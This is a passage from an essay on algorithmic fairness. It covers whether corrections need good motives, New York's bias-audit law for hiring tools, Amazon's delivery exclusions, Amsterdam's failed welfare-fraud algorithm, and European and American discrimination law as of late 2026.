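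The theory also gives less support to the demand about motive than it seems to. It is about whether a firm cares more about some applicants than others, and the publicity-minded firm may be equally indifferent to all of them. That would be a serious fault, but not favouritism. The careless firm's cut-off is not evidence of how much it cares about any applicant, because nobody chose it. Equal concern can explain why a prejudiced threshold is unfair without implying that every correction must come from a desire for justice.

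Motive may also matter because treatment can express respect or disregard. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fair machine learning implicitly appeals to distributive equality, which concerns who gets which goods. If equality also means that people regard one another as equals, two firms could give women the same interviews but differ in whether they treat them as equals. If a woman finds an email that calls the new cut-off a publicity stunt, she has reason to feel that the firm used her.

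However, Deborah Hellman argued in a 2008 book that a practice can demean people because of its meaning in their society, whatever its author intended. Jackson's closure of its swimming pools insulted Black residents because of the history of segregation that everyone there knew, and would have done so even if some councillors had worried only about the budget. On this version of the argument, the motive behind a policy, whether kind or cynical, does not determine whether the policy is demeaning. The woman who found the email may deserve an apology, but raising the cut-off to 70 again would not help her.

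### Why permissibility seldom depends on intention

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions seldom determine whether an action is permissible. He starts from how people decide what to do. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory when civilians live nearby. The answer depends on what destroying the factory would achieve and how many civilians would die. It would be odd to tell him to examine his feelings and go ahead only if he would regret the deaths.

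The director of the publicity-minded firm is in a similar position when she asks whether she may lower the cut-off for women. She ought to check the appraisals and consider what other people would lose by the change. If fairness required the right motive, and she found that she cared only about press coverage, she would have to leave the cut-off at 70 until her character improved, and the women the firm rejected in the meantime would suffer for her faults.

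For Scanlon, motives still affect how much blame or credit someone deserves, what her action means to other people and what she is likely to do next. There are also exceptions, because some actions lose their point without the right attitude. If the publicity-minded firm apologised insincerely to women it had passed over, the apology would be defective in a way that the new cut-off is not.

The Supreme Court used a related argument when it allowed Jackson to close its pools. The majority thought it futile to strike down a law because of its supporters' motives, since a council could pass the same law again and give a better reason. Someone who finds the closure unjust doesn't need to dispute this. The city cited safety and cost, and a critic can reject those reasons on their merits, without first proving what the councillors were thinking. (In 1976 the Court made discriminatory purpose central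 to claims under the Equal Protection Clause, so American constitutional law has not followed Scanlon's view.)

Structural injustice gives a further reason to doubt that an intervention needs the right motive. In Young's story, Sandy faces homelessness although nobody wishes her harm. If a zoning official approved cheap apartments near the mall only to please a builder, Sandy would still have somewhere to live. In Kasirzadeh's story, a lender that cared equally about every applicant would still have left Mandy, the borrower, unable to pay the rent.

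An injustice that arose without bad motives may still take good ones to repair. Some of the people who share political responsibility, in Young's sense, have to care enough to organise the others. Good motives are therefore useful for repair, and perhaps necessary in practice, even if the resulting policy would be just as fair without them.

### What New York's bias-audit law produced

Companies that sell hiring software have strong reasons to look fair. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas and two colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors. Many advertised their tools as reducing bias but disclosed little about how they had built or validated them. Vendors that did describe their methods often referred to the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on selection rates. Like demographic parity, the rule does not test whether a tool chooses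 as carefully among women as among men.

New York City then tried to make employers publish such comparisons. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion without a bias audit from the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8.

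The law sets no minimum ratio. Its supporters expected employers to move towards fairer tools because of publicity, the risk of discrimination claims and applicants' choices, so the law relied on employers having much the same motive as the publicity-minded firm.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or is exempt, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23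 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues point out that a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which could cost far more than the fine for not publishing, at most $1,500 per violation per day.

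A larger collection of audits gave less favourable results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that few individual ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios. About one report in six used "test data" instead of records from actual hiring. In some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random, so the resulting ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

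Missing information was a more common problem, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above had 100 more applicants whose sex was not recorded. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 200, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If the tool had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.4. When Gerchick and colleagues made the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, taking each group in turn, 70 percent of the ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 percent, which is a more plausible estimate of how many ratios could be too low, though it is still based on the worst case for whom the tools selected.

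Enforcement was weak as well. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that her agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had seen few complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Complaints may have been few because callers could not get through. In the state comptroller's audit that December, 75 percent of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

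The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the mayor has increased the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and advises employers to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspections could make it riskier for employers to stay silent, but the law still doesn't require a fair result.

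The evidence does not support blaming all of this on bad motives. An employer might have corrected a biased tool and kept the audit private on a lawyer's advice. Another might have published a favourable audit because it was proud of treating applicants well. The law gave both employers reasons to publish good results and hide bad ones. Their decisions about publishing are therefore better evidence of what happens when lawmakers reward the appearance of fairness than of what employers care about.

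Other states have changed those incentives. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer that cares only about its legal costs would have some reason to test its software and correct it. Neither law depends on employers becoming more virtuous, although both will need competent enforcement.

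### Finding a reason after choosing the policy

There is still good reason to be suspicious of motives. To justify an intervention, an institution has to say how an injustice produces the gap, and, as Elster warns, people can choose a causal model to suit a policy they already want.

Suppose women at the publicity-minded firm score eight points lower than men on average. While the newspapers are interested, the firm's consultants could attribute all eight points to biased managers and recommend a cut-off of 62. When interviews become expensive, other consultants could attribute the gap to differences in experience and recommend going back to 70. Each report might cite real research, but if the managers' penalty is five points, both recommendations are wrong. The repairing firm can make the same mistake even with a better motive, because people who badly want to help women may accept the first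 explanation that lets them.

A known motive should therefore affect how carefully others check a diagnosis, but it can't show whether the diagnosis is right. The firm could remove names from a sample of work, have outsiders grade it and compare the grades with the managers' appraisals. It could also decide beforehand how large a penalty would justify each cut-off. These precautions make it harder for a firm to arrange a convenient answer, and they work the same way whether the firm is cynical or sincere.

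The arguments therefore support requiring an intervention to address an identified injustice, but not requiring whoever adopts it to act for that reason. The careless firm's cut-off was fair to applicants before anyone understood why, but the firm could not defend it until someone had checked the appraisals. Once someone has, the firm should keep the cut-off, even though it began as a typing error. The publicity-minded firm should keep its cut-off too. Its employees have good reason to ask for an annual check of the appraisals and a written commitment to act on the results, because they can't count on the newspapers to stay interested.

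## Who may decide to correct injustice with an algorithm

Press attention made Amazon change an algorithmic decision in 2016, although nobody had settled how much the company owed the people it had left out. A year earlier, Amazon had begun offering free same-day delivery in 27 American metropolitan areas to members of Prime, a subscription that cost $99 a year everywhere. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) reports that two Bloomberg journalists writing about the service noticed that it skipped the South Side of Chicago. They compared the delivery areas with census data and found that Amazon largely excluded majority-Black ZIP codes in six metropolitan areas. In Boston, one of the six, Amazon delivered to every ZIP code bordering Roxbury but not to Roxbury itself, where about 59 percent of residents were Black (Fortune, 2016).

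A company spokesman said Amazon looked first for ZIP codes with many Prime members and did not consider ethnic composition. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg also found no evidence that Amazon had used race. But people have less reason to join Prime where it offers less, so this rule could leave a neighbourhood without the service indefinitely.

Narayanan considers Amazon's cost-based choice unjust because it perpetuated the effects of segregation. He finds it harder to say how much of those effects one company must repair. Suppose a service reaches 90 percent of a city's white residents and 45 percent of its Black residents. If the company's only duty is to ignore race, it may have nothing to correct. If it owes both groups equal access, it has to raise Black residents' coverage to 90 percent or cut white residents' coverage to 45. If it owes Black residents something for past exclusion,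 it might have to serve their neighbourhoods first. Narayanan points out that researchers can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He thinks the choice belongs to democratic politics, in which he includes public debate as well as elections.

The Amazon case ended roughly as he would recommend. A senator wrote to the company, Boston's mayor put pressure on it, and about two weeks after the investigation appeared, Amazon agreed to serve every ZIP code in the 27 cities, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016). The public got what it wanted without a vote. The case was easy, though, because no existing customer lost anything. The debate also depended on two journalists, one of whom happened to know Chicago's neighbourhoods.

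### What a majority may decide

A majority may be content to leave an injustice against a minority in place. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, and elected politicians had demanded the tough enforcement behind the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Some fairness researchers have told him that changing public opinion takes too long, and that marginalised communities have waited long enough. He replies that acting on this argument, whatever its moral merits, is strategically unwise because the public will fiercely resist a correction it dislikes. His reply is about what works, so it doesn't show that the public has a right to refuse.

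The case for democratic authority is stronger for some corrections than for others. A firm whose managers take five points off women's appraisals is committing the wrong itself and needs no public mandate to stop. Repairing the effects of segregation is different if it takes jobs or loans from people who did not cause the segregation. Those people should have a say in how society shares the burden, and a company's engineers have no special right to decide for them.

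A majority has the right to decide who bears the burden of correcting an injustice, but not to keep wronging a minority. Constitutional rights and discrimination laws exist partly to prevent that. Legislatures passed most discrimination laws, so a judge who enforces one against current public opinion is not simply overriding democracy.

### Reparation and refusal

Davis, Williams and Yang, two sociologists and a computer scientist, think designers have a duty to reduce inequality whether or not they caused it. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, they argue that an algorithm that distributes resources can reinforce, worsen or reduce existing inequalities, so no design is neutral. They want algorithms to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically denied them, especially people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They therefore reject fairness in the sense of treating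 everyone the same.

One of their examples is the résumé screener that Amazon abandoned. Its developers removed applicants' sex from the data, but they had trained it on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce, and it gave lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. The usual remedy would be to hide such clues to an applicant's sex more thoroughly, whereas a reparative screener could use them in women's favour.

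Reparation normally requires a wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis, Williams and Yang drop this requirement because structural injustice seldom has such links. They acknowledge that Young, whose account of structural injustice is otherwise similar to theirs, thought reparation fitted it poorly. The link normally determines how much the victim should get and who should provide it, so dropping it leaves both questions open. The American transplant network could calculate how much waiting time each patient had lost because of its kidney equation. Nobody can calculate how much a job applicant has lost because of centuries of sexism, and the men who would lose interviews may have done nothing wrong. Davis, Williams and Yang want social theorists and computer scientists to design these systems together, but neither profession has the authority to settle such questions for everyone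 else.

They would also omit or abolish some systems. One reason is that a tool can distract people from a broken institution. Narayanan calls fairness corrections to hiring software "a bandage for a bandage," because the software already hides that employers don't know how to choose staff. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

Another reason is that the people who would be subject to a system may not want it. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and that offering them a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. A government that goes ahead anyway needs a better justification than the approval of taxpayers on whom the algorithm will never be used. Amsterdam's welfare department faced this objection when it tried to build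 a fair algorithm.

### Amsterdam's fraud algorithm

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm meant to take over the first check. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the hope was for fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and savings of €2.4 million a year.

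The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, limited it to 15 features and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It consulted data protection officials and the firm Deloitte, listed the system in a public register and later gave journalists its code. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before adopting an algorithm.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the model's first version.

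| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, whether the model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the total one divides by. A flag was more likely to be right for a non-Dutch applicant, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. But equalizing that measure would not equalize the risk to blameless applicants. The figures imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch ones needed investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch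 figure in the third row to 13.7 percent, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 percent of blameless Dutch ones.

The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. One common method gives a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western applicants who needed investigation and the 40 non-Western applicants who didn't, and a weight of 0.83 to everyone else. In the weighted data, half of each group needed investigation, so the model no longer learns a connection between nationality and needing investigation.

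This treats the difference between the groups as an error in the records, which the city had not established. Its test of caseworkers suggested the opposite, since they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Still, in the city's tests the reweighted model flagged innocent people of Western and non-Western nationality about equally often. It also seemed better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. But the correction widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for.

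The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications (between June and August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports). It flagged more people than caseworkers normally did and was no better at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. In November the official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

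Part of the failure probably came from a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the people in the training data needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias, though chance may have contributed because there were so few applications. The project manager wanted another year to work on it. The pilot shows that a careful team's algorithm can pass the team's own tests on past data and still fail on new applicants, which is a strong argument for small pilots that officials are willing to stop. It doesn't prove that a fair fraud algorithm is impossible.

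Despite this care, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, still objected. It persuaded the developers to drop age and several other features, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment altogether, calling it "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month set for the pilot to begin, after years of work. If democratic politics is the right place to decide whether to profile welfare applicants, Amsterdam held the debate far too late.

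Stopping the pilot also risked injustice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted higher benefits, less paperwork and less suspicion, which a better way of choosing whom to investigate could not provide. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that algorithm flagged someone by mistake, the person would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

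### Prevention and positive action in Europe

A developer who corrects a model for race or sex also has to ask whether the correction is itself discrimination. European Union law forbids direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. It allows positive action, the European term for affirmative action, within strict limits.

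The EU's Court of Justice drew these limits mainly in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke*, a German employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man under a policy that favoured women at levels where they were underrepresented. The court ruled against the policy because it gave women automatic priority. It later accepted a similar policy that allowed exceptions when an individual man's circumstances favoured him. In another case, it rejected a university's policy of appointing a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

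By these standards, a lower cut-off for women would usually be unlawful if it counts as positive action. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a firm might be allowed to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal. The firm could then prefer a woman with 0.90 to a man with 0.92, as long as a person reviewed the case and could decide otherwise.

But Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections are not positive action. Calling them positive action assumes that the uncorrected model is neutral, but there are three places where it may not be.

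- The data may be biased. If managers mark women down, a model trained on their appraisals gives men an unearned advantage, and removing that advantage is not a favour to women.
- The model may be less accurate for one group. Heart disease can look different in women, for example, so a model may need to know a patient's sex to serve women as well as men.
- The rule for acting on predictions reflects a choice about who should benefit. Austria's employment service gave less help to job seekers with very poor prospects and called its system objective, while Sweden used similar predictions to give such people more help.

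The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of Breeze, a dating app that recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often than others. The company asked whether correcting this was preferential treatment. The institute said that it was not, and that Breeze had to take measures.

The argument works best when someone can show what is wrong with the data or the model. An employer who merely equalises selection rates may overcorrect, because unequal schooling may explain part of the gap, and the excess would be positive action. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between correction and positive action depends on what one considers the normal state of society, and doubt that it can be sharp. They would prefer a legal duty to prevent discrimination, under which developers would have to justify their target variable, their model's accuracy for each group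 and their rule for using its predictions. This duty would make developers produce the evidence that courts need, though courts would still have to decide which preventive measures go too far.

Developers also need data on ethnicity, religion or health to find some of these biases, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines an exception in the original text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers replaced it in July 2026 with a broader one, Article 4a. Under this article (EU AI Act, *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*), developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to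 the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new article extends this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force, but they postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU, these duties apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028. Until then, developers may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not require them to look. Article 4a also does not specify which corrections are lawful. A firm that used ethnicity data to set separate cut-offs would still have to satisfy the Court of Justice.

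### American law in December 2026

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others without sufficient reason. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991. As in the earlier fitness test example, a disparity alone does not settle the case, because the employer can still defend the practice as job-related.

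An employer can therefore break the law by ignoring a disparity or by correcting it in the wrong way. If an unreliable test screens out too many women, keeping it risks a disparate impact claim, and giving women a lower cut-off is disparate treatment. Replacing the test with a better one that applies to everyone is the safest course.

In a June 2023 ruling that still stands, the US Supreme Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Weerts and colleagues note that its statements of principle may also limit affirmative action outside universities. American lawyers disagree about whether equality forbids the government from classifying people by race at all or requires it to dismantle racial hierarchy. The ruling favours the first view, which leaves little room for algorithmic reparation based on race.

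President Trump went further in April 2025 with an executive order that aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*. Federal agencies have since carried out much of it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It did so without first taking public comments, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for lending in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports. The Transportation Department followed in June and the Education Department in July. By October the Department of Health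 and Human Services had done the same, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* points out that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and state laws. But in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal employment commission's guidelines on such claims are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, Courthouse News, 2026) reports that the department would presume selection procedures to be job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. An employer who judges call-centre applicants by how they pop virtual balloons might fail even that standard. The opinion does not bind the courts, but the commission is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according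 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate impact case that could affect employers.

The administration argues that liability for unequal results pressures employers to make decisions based on race. This is a fair objection to software that equalises selection rates by changing whichever scores are easiest to change. It is much weaker against corrections like replacing the hospital score that predicted patients' costs with one that predicts illness, because the new score applies the same formula to everyone. The new rules do not forbid that correction, but they make it harder for patients to demand it. Private parties already could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, as the National Law Review explains, so they depended on federal agencies to act. If a hospital kept the old score today, Black patients challenging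 it under Title VI would have to show intentional discrimination.
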